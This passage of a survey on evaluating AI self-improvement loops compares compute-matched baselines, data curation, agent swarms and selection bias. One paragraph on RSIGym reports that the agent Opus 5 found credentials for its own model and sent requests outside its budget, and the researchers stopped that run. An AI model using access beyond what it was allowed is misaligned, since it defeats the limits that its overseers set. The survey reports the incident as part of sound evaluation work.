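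| One pass, equal final training set, no filter | 4T | 4T | 8PT | 24PT | 32PT |
| One pass, equal total, same filter | 54T | 5.4T | 108PT | 32PT | 140PT |
| One pass, equal total, stricter filter | 58T | 4T | 116PT | 24PT | 140PT |

The arm with no filter trains its final model on as many tokens as the loop does, but uses less than a quarter of the compute. A fair control generates and filters data once from the starting model and uses the full 140PT. The extra compute can go to more data or a stricter filter, and researchers should choose between them on the development tasks, at the budget they plan to use. The best filter for a small budget may be a poor one for a large budget, because a very strict filter can leave so little data that a long training run repeats the same examples many times.

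A loop can still have an advantage over this control. If the starting model solves a problem 2% of the time, ten samples have only an 18% chance of including a correct solution. After one round of training, the model might solve the problem much more often and supply better data for the next round. The one-pass arm can partly make up for this by sampling more, since 100 samples have an 87% chance of including a correct solution. But it gets no data from problems that the starting model never solves.

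### Agents that revise a training set

In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents can curate training data over repeated rounds. Four coding agents each had up to $500 and 16 hours per benchmark to improve Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, an open model, on six benchmarks. In each round, the agent built a training set and chose from a few permitted training settings. A shared service then started again from the base model, trained it on that set with LoRA, and gave the agent scores and logs.

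In 14 of the 24 runs, a later attempt beat the first valid one. Of the 23 runs that continued after reaching their best score, 18 (78.26%) ended on a lower-scoring attempt, and the other five only matched their best. The 78.26% is less serious than it sounds, because a run that continues past its best score can, by definition, only tie it or fall short, and the agent can still submit the model from its best attempt.

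A comparison with chance is more informative. The runs had a median of 4.5 valid attempts. If feedback made no difference, the first attempt would be best in perhaps a quarter of the runs, or six of 24, but it was best in ten. This is a rough check, because the number of attempts ranged from 2 to 15 and the agents decided when to stop. Still, it gives little reason to think later attempts were generally better than first ones.

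Some runs did gain a lot from repetition. On AIME 2026, a set of competition mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 5 stayed below 15% for eight attempts and then jumped to 55%. On the same benchmark, gpt-5.6-terra scored highest on its first attempt.

No arm of the main experiment spends the whole budget on one carefully curated dataset. The closest evidence comes from running Claude Sonnet 5 at two levels of reasoning effort on SWE-bench Verified.

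| Reasoning effort | First attempt | Best attempt | Training and sampling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25% | 44% | $181.70 |
| Maximum | 36% | 49% | $401.70 |

More effort raised the first attempt's score by 11 points, while repeated attempts at the lower effort raised the score by 19. Repetition therefore seems to have helped more than extra effort on this benchmark. But each effort level was run only once, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be higher than the first even without any learning.

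Meng and colleagues gave all the agents the same limits, but spending ranged from $4.80 to $363.77. These figures cover the service that trains and runs the target model. They presumably leave out the agents' own reasoning and the solutions that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote as training data, which could be a large part of the generation cost. The researchers also used the same tasks to choose a model and to score it.

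The simplest baseline is the untrained model, and in one experiment it scored higher than the trained versions. Kimi K2.6 was both the researcher and the model being trained, and it was tested on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Untrained, it scored 33%. Its first scored attempt at training reached 8%. It then found that its conversion script had dropped tool call results from the training examples. Repairing the data and training more gently raised the score to 21%.

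The agent finally submitted a model that it had trained for one step on one 39-token example, which scored 22%. That training should have changed almost nothing, so the 11-point gap from the untrained model is odd. The gap could be due to chance, since scores on 100 tasks are noisy, or the trained versions may have had a problem unrelated to their data.

### A gain on six tasks

A later system from the same group, *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), lets the agent change the training data, the harness or both. When Claude Opus 5 could change only the data, the target model succeeded in 6 more of 300 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and 5 fewer of 267 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. These were single runs, and the training settings were fixed, which may have left the agent little room to improve anything.

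In one case study, Qwen3.8-27B tried to improve itself on SkillsBench, a set of professional tasks such as data analysis and office work. It compared several versions of itself on six tasks. The starting model scored 0.5816, a version trained on 472 examples scored 0.7500, and a version trained on 856 examples scored 0.5833. Qwen submitted the 472-example version, which scored 0.5626 on the full set of 37 tasks, slightly below the starting model's 0.5666.

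The gain of 0.17 on six tasks was probably mostly luck, inflated by picking the highest of several scores. If the six tasks are among the 37, a real gain of that size on them alone would have raised the full average by about 0.03. Choosing between filters on the same six tasks could have led to the same mistake in a one-pass arm, so the result is more evidence that small development sets are unreliable than evidence against repeated curation.

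Another run shows where repetition can help. Opus 5 had to improve the target model on Terminal-Bench using data alone and without internet access. Its training set grew from 45 examples to 1,691, but the five versions it evaluated during that time scored 3.4% to 5.6%. Opus 5 worked out that its data format mixed the model's reasoning into its replies, which taught the model not to reason. A version that separated them scored 10.1% in development but 7.9% in the final test, below the starting model's 10.5%. A one-pass arm with the same formatting mistake would have given the agent no chance to find it, so the control needs a pilot run.

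The $500 limit in RSIGym excludes the research agent's own inference. In one run, Opus 5 used this loophole: it found the credentials for its own model and sent 15 requests to models outside its budget. The requests would have cost about $0.06, but Meng and colleagues stopped the run and excluded it.

### Three rounds of training on heart recordings

*ECG-RSI* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used repeated curation to teach Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to interpret electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Each round went as follows:

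1. Score the current model on 3,000 feedback questions to find its weaknesses.
2. Build three sets of 10,000 new questions. One covers weak categories, one contrasts diagnoses that the model confuses, and one changes the mix of difficulty and question types.
3. Train three copies of the current model, each on one new set plus all the data kept earlier.
4. Keep the copy with the best score on a separate selection set.

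The external score is an average over seven benchmarks.

| After round | Errors on feedback questions | External score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 39.6% | 30.15 | – |
| 1 | 32.8% | 43.22 | 13.07 |
| 2 | 26.8% | 46.23 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 21.3% | 46.61 | 0.38 |

Errors on the feedback questions fell by five to seven points in every round, while the external gains almost disappeared, so the feedback set is a poor guide to progress elsewhere. However, the shrinking gains don't show that one pass would have done as well. A model usually learns the most from the first 10,000 questions in a new field, however they were chosen, so the gains from a fixed mixture might have shrunk too.

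In the second round, Wang and colleagues tested the choice of data more directly. Starting from the same model, they added 10,000 questions chosen in different ways. Ordinary questions raised the external score by 0.93 points, a fixed mixture that included edited heart recordings by 2.34, and a mixture guided by the model's errors by 3.01. The fixed mixture therefore achieved 78% of the guided mixture's gain.

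Even the remaining 0.67 points may not come from feedback. The guided arm's score matches that of the winner among the three copies trained in the second round, while the fixed arm seems to have had only one try. The paper also gives a standard deviation of 1.40 for the first-round score, about twice the difference.

The loop uses much more compute than a one-pass arm that adds the same number of questions. In the first round, 10,000 accepted questions required 16,193 candidates. If the other sets had similar rejection rates, three sets per round would take about 48,600 candidates for every 10,000 questions that the loop keeps. The training sets also grow from 10,000 to 20,000 and then 30,000 questions, and three copies train on each. In total, the loop trains on six times as many examples as a single run on the final 30,000 would. A one-pass arm could have used that compute to try several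 fixed mixtures.

Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. A table of three training seeds starts from the same 30.15 but gives average scores of 33.40, 35.26 and 37.82 after the three rounds. These gains of 3.25, 1.86 and 2.56 don't shrink steadily. In another table, the overall development scores of the starting model and the first-round winner are 30.15 and 43.22, identical to their external scores. This could be a copying error, but if it isn't, the external benchmarks may have influenced which model the loop kept.

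### Skills supplied by people and skills written by agents

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much curated text helps agents without a self-improvement loop. Each of its 87 tasks comes with skills that human contributors drew from public repositories or their own experience. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, these skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

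For three of the combinations, the researchers also had an agent write its own skills. The agent read the task and wrote the skills in one session without solving it, then attempted the task in a fresh session with only those skills. The table gives pass rates in per cent.

| Agent | No skills | Skills from people | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 61.2 | 34.9 |
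| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 66.5 | 35.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 60.8 | 24.5 |

The self-written skills did worse than no skills at all, despite using extra compute. Part of the reason is that in 10 of 12 audited attempts with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skills used up the effort needed for the task. Other skills were wrong. One gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agent that relied on it calculated a mass off by a factor of 1,000.

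These agents wrote their skills once and never tested them, so the result is not evidence against a loop that scores its skills and drops the bad ones. It does show that human-written instructions can be a much stronger baseline than instructions the model writes itself, so beating the model's own instructions doesn't establish that a loop beats curation.

The 16.6-point gain probably overstates what curated skills would add elsewhere. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference, and they supplied each task with the skills meant for it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that performance drops substantially when agents have to decide which skills to load and find them among irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues also didn't include a control with irrelevant text of the same length. More text isn't necessarily better, though, since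 the most exhaustive skills added only 0.7 points, compared with about 20 for short and standard-length ones.

SkillsBench's tasks have changed between versions, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. *SoK* (2026) cites an early version in which self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), some tasks kept their names while their instructions, skills or environments changed. A loop and its curation baseline should therefore run on the same version.

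### A knowledge base curated over ten generations

*Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* repeatedly curates a knowledge base of text. In each generation, one fresh agent attempts every unsolved task and posts what it learned to a forum for that task. Agents then discuss which lessons hold across tasks, and a model condenses the surviving claims into notes for the next generation. The table compares this system with two loops that rewrite the agent's code. All three use Claude Haiku 4.5.

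| Tasks solved (cost) | Knowledge base | HyperAgents | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 86.7% ($76) | 70% ($234) | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 82.7% ($80) | 60% ($188) | – |
| Polyglot | 68.0% ($126) | 52% ($190) | 58% ($281) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 64.0% ($208) | 42% ($431) | 54% ($713) |

The knowledge base solved more tasks for less money on all four benchmarks, so a larger budget can't explain its lead. The lead is also large, but the two code-rewriting loops had only one run each, compared with three for the knowledge base.

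The scores don't show how much the curated notes contributed. Tasks leave the pool once an agent solves them, so a hard task gets up to ten attempts over ten generations and needs only one success to count as solved. Plain retries could account for much of the score. The comparison lacks an arm that runs ten generations of fresh agents with an empty knowledge base and uses the money saved by not running forums for further attempts. Another arm could condense the first generation's lessons into notes once and keep them fixed.

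The paper also reports that the notes improve scores on held-out tasks and help models from another family. Repeated attempts at the original tasks can't explain those gains, so the gains are better evidence that the notes contain something useful.

### Which budgets match

None of these studies compares a loop with one-pass curation at the same total cost.

| Study | What is equal | What is unequal or uncounted |
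|---|---|---|
| RSIBench-Data | Limits on money and time, target model, training service | Actual spending, the agents' own inference |
| RSIGym | Service budget within each experiment | Actual spending, the agents' own inference |
| ECG-RSI, second round | Starting model, number of added questions | Rejected candidates, the two discarded copies |
| SkillsBench | Tasks and software environments | Length of the prompt, human work, the session that writes the skills |
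| Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement | Model, tools available to the agents | Dollars, number of runs |

The second round of ECG-RSI comes closest to this comparison, because it has both a fixed rule and a guided one. To complete the comparison, the fixed arm would need to train three copies on three different mixtures and keep the one that scores best on the same selection set. It would also need to start from the untrained model, because its starting model had already been through one round of the loop.

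## Comparing with many agents that share the budget

A swarm baseline gives the loop's budget to several unchanged agents. Their performance depends partly on how they work together, because tokens used for messages can't be used for the task.

### How swarms work together

In a swarm of independent agents, each agent works on the whole task without communicating with the others. A fixed rule then combines their answers, for example by taking the most common one. If the agents all use the same model and harness, this is the same as parallel sampling from the static agent.

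Agents can also divide the work. A coordinator might send one agent to read a company's financial filings and another to search the news, then write an answer from their reports.

Or the agents can read one another's histories, which record what each agent tried and how well it worked. If the swarm keeps these histories for later tasks, it has a memory, so it also needs the wiped-memory control.

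### Three ways to spend 800,000 tokens

Suppose every arm may use 800,000 tokens on a task.

| Arm | Tokens for work | Tokens for messages | Most work by one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long attempt | 800,000 | 0 | 800,000 |
| Eight separate attempts | 8 × 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Eight agents that communicate | 8 × 70,000 | 8 × 30,000 | 70,000 |

If a task takes 90,000 tokens of work and can't be split up, the communicating agents will run out of tokens before they finish, while each of the separate attempts has just enough. If the task takes 300,000 tokens and can be split into parts, the separate attempts all fail, but the communicating agents can succeed. The long attempt has enough tokens for either task, but an early wrong idea can spoil all of it.

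Each message uses tokens when an agent writes it and again for every agent that reads it. A 500-token message to all seven other agents uses 4,000 tokens (500 to write and 3,500 to read), so the message budget of 240,000 tokens allows only 60 messages, or seven or eight per agent. If each message goes only to a coordinator, it uses 1,000 tokens and the same budget allows 240. Actual token use is higher, since an agent resends the messages in its context at every later step.

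*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, on web development tasks, tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight agents, while total tokens kept rising as teams grew beyond that. Only the total matters in an equal-budget comparison. For example, a team that grows from four agents using 60,000 tokens each to eight using 50,000 each uses fewer tokens per agent, but its total rises from 240,000 to 400,000.

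### Majority voting and shared errors

Suppose five independent agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68.

Voting therefore raises the success rate from 60% to 68%. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers the success rate to 32%, because the majority is usually wrong.

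Voting works better on open questions, since wrong answers may differ from one another. The last column of this table shows the case where no two agents give the same wrong answer, the most common answer wins, and a random draw breaks ties.

| Each agent is right | Majority of five, two possible answers | Most common of five, wrong answers never match |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 93% |
| 40% | 32% | 71% |

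Real tasks usually fall between the two columns. Some tasks don't allow voting at all. For example, two correct patches for the same bug rarely have identical text, so a coding swarm needs tests or a judge to choose a patch.

These figures all assume that the agents err independently, but copies of one model share their training and instructions, so they tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose all five agents give the same answer on half the yes-or-no questions, with that answer right 60% of the time, and err independently on the other half. The vote is then right 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 68% = 64% of the time, which is half the gain that fully independent errors would give. Adding agents doesn't solve this. With 101 agents, the vote would be right about 98% of the time if all errors were independent, but only about 79% of the time if the agents still gave the same answer on half the questions.

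Researchers can check for shared errors by counting how often two agents give the same wrong answer to a task. If this happens often, a larger swarm is a poor use of the budget and a weak baseline for a self-improvement loop to beat.

### One agent against four kinds of team

Debate is an older method that tries to get more out of a group of agents than a vote does. The agents read one another's answers and revise their own before settling on one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites early work by Du and colleagues that used debate to improve reasoning. It also cites a 2023 study by Smit and colleagues, which found that debate did not reliably beat self-consistency, where a single model answers several times and the most common answer is chosen.

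Kim and colleagues ran a larger comparison on tasks that require many steps, and extended it in 2026. It covers 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. The nine models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may behave differently. The paper compares a single agent with independent agents, agents that debate, agents under a coordinator, and a hybrid in which coordinated agents can also talk to one another. The table gives average success rates in per cent for three of these setups.

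| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57 | 17 | 28 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing code) | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34 | 35 | 28 |

Teams won clearly only on financial analysis, where all four kinds beat the single agent. Those tasks were easy to divide. In one example, one agent researched news and regulation, another company filings and a third effects on operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. The single agent researched the same topics one search at a time and made little progress on any of them. Debate scored slightly higher than the single agent on office tasks (66% against 63%) and web research (35% against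 32%).

All four teams did much worse than the single agent on PlanCraft, where each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. The coordinated team had one agent research the recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work. The teams also had fewer steps per agent, because the single agent and each team had the same limit on total steps.

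The poor scores of independent agents in Kim and colleagues' study aren't evidence against a swarm that votes, because the study joined the agents' outputs together without a vote or any other comparison. That was a reasonable way to isolate the effect of working in parallel. The paper also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, but this figure comes from an analysis of tokens in the agents' logs. Over the first four benchmarks in the table, the independent agents' failure rate was 63.0%, only 1.2 times the single agent's 53.4%.

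### Were the token budgets equal?

Kim and colleagues state that they matched total reasoning tokens across all arms, at an average of 4,800 per trial. But they also report that the teams had 1.6 to 6.2 times the token budget of a single agent. These multiples may not measure tokens, because they are the same as the ratios of turns, which averaged 7.2 for the single agent and 11.4 to 44.3 for the teams.

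Token use does seem to have differed, based on a third set of figures. The single agent had 67.7 successes for a given number of tokens, and the coordinated team had 21.5. Their success rates were nearly identical, at 46.6% and 46.3%, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. The figures may be consistent if "reasoning tokens" leave out messages and repeated context. It is safer to treat the study as a comparison with an equal limit on steps.

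If the teams did use more tokens, their losses on planning are even more convincing, since they lost with a larger budget. Their 28-point gain on financial analysis is too large to dismiss, but it is less secure because the single agent probably stopped well before its token limit. The comparison is missing a single agent that spends its remaining tokens on more searches or fresh attempts.

### Choosing the team before the test

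Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents bring diminishing returns once a single agent solves about 45% of tasks. There is less room to improve above that level, so this is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Debate still gained 3.5 points on office tasks, where the single agent scored 63%, while the coordinator lost 7 points on command-line tasks, where it scored 34%. (These last results come from only 20 tasks per combination, with a typical 95% interval of 20 points either way.)

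The statistical support is also weaker than the paper suggests. The claim depends on an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, which is only suggestive after correcting for multiple tests. The result that passes both of the paper's checks is that tasks on which a single agent does well are also easier for teams.

Performance also depends on team size. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it peaked at seven agents and then fell, while debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer. Mixing models helped little, though it might be expected to reduce shared errors. In a preliminary test on web research, mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher than teams using only the stronger model, and mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower.

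With so much variation, a researcher could easily pick a swarm that loses. The swarm should get a search budget as well, for trying different team sizes, roles and message limits on the development tasks. Otherwise, a loop that has tested dozens of harnesses has an unfair advantage over a team set up with little tuning.

### Agents that learn from one another's histories

In *SAGE*, Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents learn more from a group's attempts than from their own. In one arm, DeepSeek-V3.2, Doubao, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5 could each read the histories of all five models after every round. In the other, each model worked alone and saw only its own history. The three arenas were a machine-learning research task, a trading game called DrugWars and the board game Splendor.

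The abstract says that each lone agent gets the same number of attempts, which could mean as many as one member of the group or as many as all five together. The paper's method section gives the lone agent the group's total. If each member makes one attempt per round, the comparison looks like this:

| Per round | Member of the group | Lone agent |
|---|---|---|
| Its own attempts | 1 | 5 |
| Other models' attempts it can read | 4 | 0 |
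| Attempts added to the history | 5 | 5 |

Both arms learn from the same number of attempts, so the comparison tests which arm's attempts are more useful. A single agent with five attempts is much like five copies of the same model that pool their histories. *SAGE* therefore measures the value of having different models in the group, and provides little evidence about the value of having more agents.

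If a group member beats its lone counterpart with a fifth of the practice, that is good evidence that the other members' histories helped. A member that does worse may only have needed more practice of its own. One run of the group produces five experienced agents, and producing them separately would take five times as many attempts. The ratio in tokens or dollars could differ, because the models have different prices and their attempts vary in length.

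On machine-learning research, no agent showed a confirmed gain from the group. This result comes from five repeats of a single task, so it is only weak evidence that the group didn't help. The judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi-K2.5, were also among the contestants.

In DrugWars, an agent starts with $5,000 in cash and $5,000 of debt and trades six goods for 30 days. All agents in a round face the same prices and events. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 did better in the group than alone, and Kimi-K2.5 did worse. The confidence intervals for all three differences exclude zero. The other two models showed no clear difference. The amount of history an agent could read doesn't seem to explain who gained, since DeepSeek gained with its context cut at 96,000 tokens, while Gemini showed no clear gain with a limit of about a million.

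DeepSeek may have gained mainly because it could read a stronger model's work. An arm in which it reads only GPT-5.4's history would test this. If DeepSeek did as well in that arm as in the full group, access to GPT-5.4's history would be enough to explain the gain, and the other agents would be unnecessary.

Pan and colleagues also tested DrugWars agents that could read full histories, a summary, or only the best traces. According to the abstract, filtered traces and summaries often did better than raw logs, but in the table of results, summaries scored lower than full histories on average. That may be because GPT-5.4 wrote each summary from at most 60,000 characters, in at most 2,500 tokens, and the agents saw nothing else from earlier rounds. But reading a summary also takes far fewer tokens than reading a full history. At an equal token budget, an agent could use the tokens it saved for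 further attempts, which a comparison at equal attempts doesn't allow.

The findings on Splendor are unclear. The abstract says that agents improved in general and did not learn to beat particular opponents, but the closing discussion says that DeepSeek learned a strategy aimed at Doubao in the pair selected for the test. Such a strategy could raise DeepSeek's score within the group without helping it against other opponents.

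### The same swarm without upgrades

When a loop upgrades a swarm, the fair baseline is the same swarm without the upgrades. It should have the same models, number of agents, roles, message limits and way of choosing an answer, and it can use the loop's search budget for more attempts. Suppose a single agent solves 50 tasks, an unchanged swarm of three solves 57 and the upgraded swarm solves 60, all with the same total budget. The upgrades then account for three of the ten extra tasks.

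If the loop started from a single agent and created the team itself, the team is one of its upgrades, and the main baseline is the starting agent with the full budget. A standard team of three is still worth including, because if it does as well as the loop's team, the builders could have got the same performance without running the loop.

Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RSIAgent*, describe a system that combines a team, exploration and memory. An actor writes programs to carry out a task on a computer. A verifier checks the result without seeing the actor's reasoning or memory, which should reduce shared errors. A third agent, the curriculum agent, invents practice tasks. The actor is GLM-5.3 by default, and the other two roles run on Kimi-K3. Before the final test, the system goes through two stages:

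1. **Broad exploration.** The curriculum agent sets about eight practice projects related to the target task, with up to four running at once. After each one, the actor updates its notes.
2. **Deep exploration.** The actor attempts the target task itself, updates its notes, and does more practice if the curriculum agent thinks it would help. It then tries the target task again.

The notes are then frozen for a final attempt. Zhu and colleagues compare the full system with the actor and verifier alone, without exploration or memory. Partial credit measures progress on a task, and full credit counts only completed tasks.

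| System | OSWorld 2.0: partial | Full | Agents' Last Exam: partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3, published result | 58.3 | – | 71.6 | 40.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, published result | 72.6 | – | 82.3 | 52.2 |
| Actor and verifier only | 72.0 | 37.8 | 83.8 | 49.3 |
| Full RSIAgent | 79.0 | 42.7 | 84.8 | 50.8 |

According to the abstract, RSIAgent enables Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to outperform GPT-6. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, the actor and verifier were already ahead of GPT-6 on partial credit before any exploration, and the full system is still behind on full credit. The published results also come from different harnesses and budgets. Running GLM-5.3 alone in the same harness would show how much the verifier adds, but the comparison doesn't include such a run.

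On OSWorld 2.0, which tests work in desktop applications, exploration and memory raised average partial credit by 7 points across 82 tasks. Only 41 of those tasks have new scores, some from retries, and the rest keep their baseline scores, so the gain on the 41 is about 14 points. At least some of the 41 were chosen because the baseline had not earned full credit on them, so a plain second attempt would probably have raised the average too.

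The budgets are far from equal. In three case studies, the system completed 11, 16 and 22 practice runs and trial attempts before its final attempt. A fair baseline would give the actor and verifier the same number of tokens for fresh attempts at the target task and have the verifier choose which result to submit.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the exploration stages separately on four tasks. The average score was 56.5 with deep exploration alone, 65.5 with broad exploration alone and 74.5 with both. But the deep-only version could do at most two practice projects, far less practice than the full system had. They also picked the four tasks from a group where scores had already improved, which favours the full system.

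Another experiment, on improving computer games, shows more clearly how much of the gain came from stored experience. It used 40 game-development tasks, with starting games from four different models. The average quality score rose from 39.0 to 49.8 with the actor and verifier, and to 53.5 when they could also use experience from earlier work. The actor and verifier had the same limits on rounds and tool calls per run with or without this experience, though the limits presumably don't cover the compute used to gather it. About three quarters of the gain was achieved without stored experience. Much of that could be due to repeated rounds of testing and revision, which a single agent could also do.

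To separate RSIAgent's parts, each of these arms would need the same total budget:

| Arm | What its lead over the row above measures |
|---|---|
| Actor alone, with repeated attempts | – |
| Actor and verifier, with repeated attempts | Checking by a separate agent |
| The same, with notes kept from earlier attempts at the target task | Memory |
| The same, with practice tasks from the curriculum agent | Exploration |

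The existing baseline uses the same agents as the second row but without the repeated attempts, so its 7-point deficit on OSWorld 2.0 combines the effects of memory, exploration and a smaller budget.

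## Separating improvement from selection and chance

A loop selects which versions of an agent to keep by comparing their scores, which are noisy. The same agent might solve 47 of 100 tasks in one run and 54 in the next. With or without equal budgets, a loop that scores many versions and keeps the highest scorer therefore tends to keep lucky ones, and its score rises even if no version is better than the starting agent.

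### A loop in which nothing improves

Chen and colleagues calculate how large this effect can be in a "null loop", where no proposal changes the agent's true ability. The loop scores the starting agent and N proposals on the same development tasks, and accepts each proposal that scores higher than the current version. The errors in the scores are independent and come from the same continuous distribution.

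The loop accepts the i-th version it scores only if that version has the highest score so far. Since all versions are equally good, the probability of this is 1/i. The starting agent is version 1, so the expected number of accepted changes is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1).

With 99 useless proposals, this comes to about 4.2. The loop ends up with the version that had the highest of 100 scores. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that score is on average 2.51 standard deviations too high. The starting agent's score has an average error of zero, so the expected false gain is also 2.51 standard deviations.

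Suppose there are 100 development tasks and every version has a 50% chance of solving each one. The standard deviation of a score is then √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The loop appears to improve the agent from 50% to about 62.5%.

| Useless proposals | Accepted changes | False gain in standard deviations | False gain with 100 tasks | With 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 1.98 | 9.9 points | 5.0 points |
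| 99 | 4.2 | 2.51 | 12.5 points | 6.3 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.24 | 16.2 points | 8.1 points |

Four accepted changes and a 12-point rise on the development tasks are therefore weak evidence that an improver works.

### Why correlated errors change the figure

In a real self-improvement loop, all versions usually attempt the same development tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, every version, including the starting agent, scores too high. This shared error cancels out when the versions are compared, so only errors that differ between versions can produce a false gain.

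If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ and every pair has correlation ρ, the expected false gain after 99 useless proposals is

2.51 × σ × √(1 − ρ).

For example, the invented agent that averages 50% varies between runs only on the 40 tasks it solves half the time. The standard deviation between runs is therefore √(40 × 0.25) = 3.2 tasks, and the false gain is 7.9 points instead of 12.5. This is equivalent to an error correlation of ρ = 0.6. If the errors are perfectly correlated, all versions get the same score and the loop accepts no changes.

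The false gain can also be larger than in the null loop. If the improver writes fixes that work only on the development tasks, later versions inherit them, and their development scores tend to overstate their true performance. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the null loop as a reference point, not an upper limit.

### What each remedy removes

| Remedy | Lucky runs | Fixes that work only on development tasks | Bias in the grader |
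|---|---|---|---|
| Score the final version again on the same tasks | Removes them | No effect | No effect |
| Score it on held-out tasks | Removes them | Removes them | No effect if the grader has the same bias |
| Run a null control | Measures their effect | Measures part of their effect | Measures part of its effect |
| Use a stricter promotion rule | Reduces them | Depends on what the improver can see | No effect |

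Scoring the final version again is the remedy that takes the least compute. In the null loop, the second score would average 50%, because it played no part in selecting the version. Chen and colleagues cite a system called Athanor, whose builders scored 23 of their best candidates again. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones, whereas chance alone would produce this for about half of them. The starting agent needs as many repeat scores as the final one, so that the comparison doesn't depend on one unlucky run.

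Held-out tasks also remove the benefit of fixes that work only on the development tasks. In the null loop, the expected gain on held-out tasks is zero. This protection weakens once researchers use the held-out tasks to choose between versions. If they score ten equally good versions on 100 held-out tasks with a 50% success rate and report the best, the reported score will be too high by an average of 1.54 standard deviations, or 7.7 percentage points. Chen and colleagues found that 11 of the 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement reported the version that scored best on the evaluation benchmark. They classed 60% of the 90 as using tasks that played no part in selection, but the share was 45% in a random sample that people checked more carefully.

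A null control repeats the loop with one component disabled. There are several ways to do this:

- **Proposals that can't help.** The loop scores the unchanged agent 99 times under different names. Any gain is luck, and the result doesn't depend on assumptions about normal or independent errors.
- **Shuffled feedback.** The improver receives scores and logs that belong to other tasks or versions. It can still propose good ideas from general knowledge, so its gain may include real improvements that didn't need feedback.
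- **Random acceptance.** The improver receives real feedback, but the loop accepts its proposals at random, at the same rate as before. This removes the effect of selecting by score.

Suppose the full loop gains 8 points on held-out tasks, the loop with shuffled feedback gains 5 and the loop with random acceptance gains 2. Accurate feedback then adds 3 points, and selection by score adds 6. The two contributions overlap, so they don't have to add up to 8. These controls take a lot of compute because each one is another run of the loop. Chen and colleagues found them in 17 of the 90 studies (19%), though they may have missed some.

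### Rules for accepting a change

A promotion rule can reduce false acceptances during the search. In RRSI, Xia and colleagues score the unchanged harness several times to estimate how much its score varies, and call this estimate the "noise band". A candidate must score no lower than the best score so far minus the noise band. The rule stops the loop from getting worse through a series of small losses, but it can still accept lucky gains. The best of 100 useless versions scores about 2.5 standard deviations too high, so it would pass.

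Testing a change only on tasks that the current agent failed adds another selection effect. The invented agent fails 50 tasks, including 20 that it solves half the time. If it retries those 50 tasks unchanged, it solves about ten. It would also fail about ten of the 50 tasks it solved before if it retried them, but a test limited to earlier failures leaves those out.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, propose a rule that checks both groups. Let Z be the current failure rate, L the points that the failed tasks add to the overall score, and δ the largest average change allowed on tasks the agent already solves. The overall gain is then at least

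L − (1 − Z)δ.

With Z = 0.5, L = 6 points and δ = 8 points, the gain is at least 2 points. The full rule also subtracts allowances for measurement error. The rule needs new reference data after each accepted change because the updated agent fails different tasks.

### How REUSE limits false acceptances

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule called REUSE. If its assumptions hold, there is at least a 95% chance that all the changes accepted during a run are true improvements, even though the loop uses the same evaluation tasks throughout. Users can choose a different percentage.

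Standard corrections for multiple tests can deal with many candidates and many rounds. However, they assume that the candidates don't depend on the evaluation tasks. In a loop, earlier results on those tasks influence what the improver proposes next. REUSE limits this influence:

1. The improver proposes K candidates, using separate development data and the record of earlier decisions.
2. REUSE compares each candidate with the current agent on the evaluation tasks. A win is a task that only the candidate solves, and a loss is one that only the current agent solves.
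3. It calculates the probability of getting at least that many wins if each win or loss were a coin toss.
4. If this probability is below a threshold, the candidate passes. If several pass, REUSE accepts the one with the largest gain.
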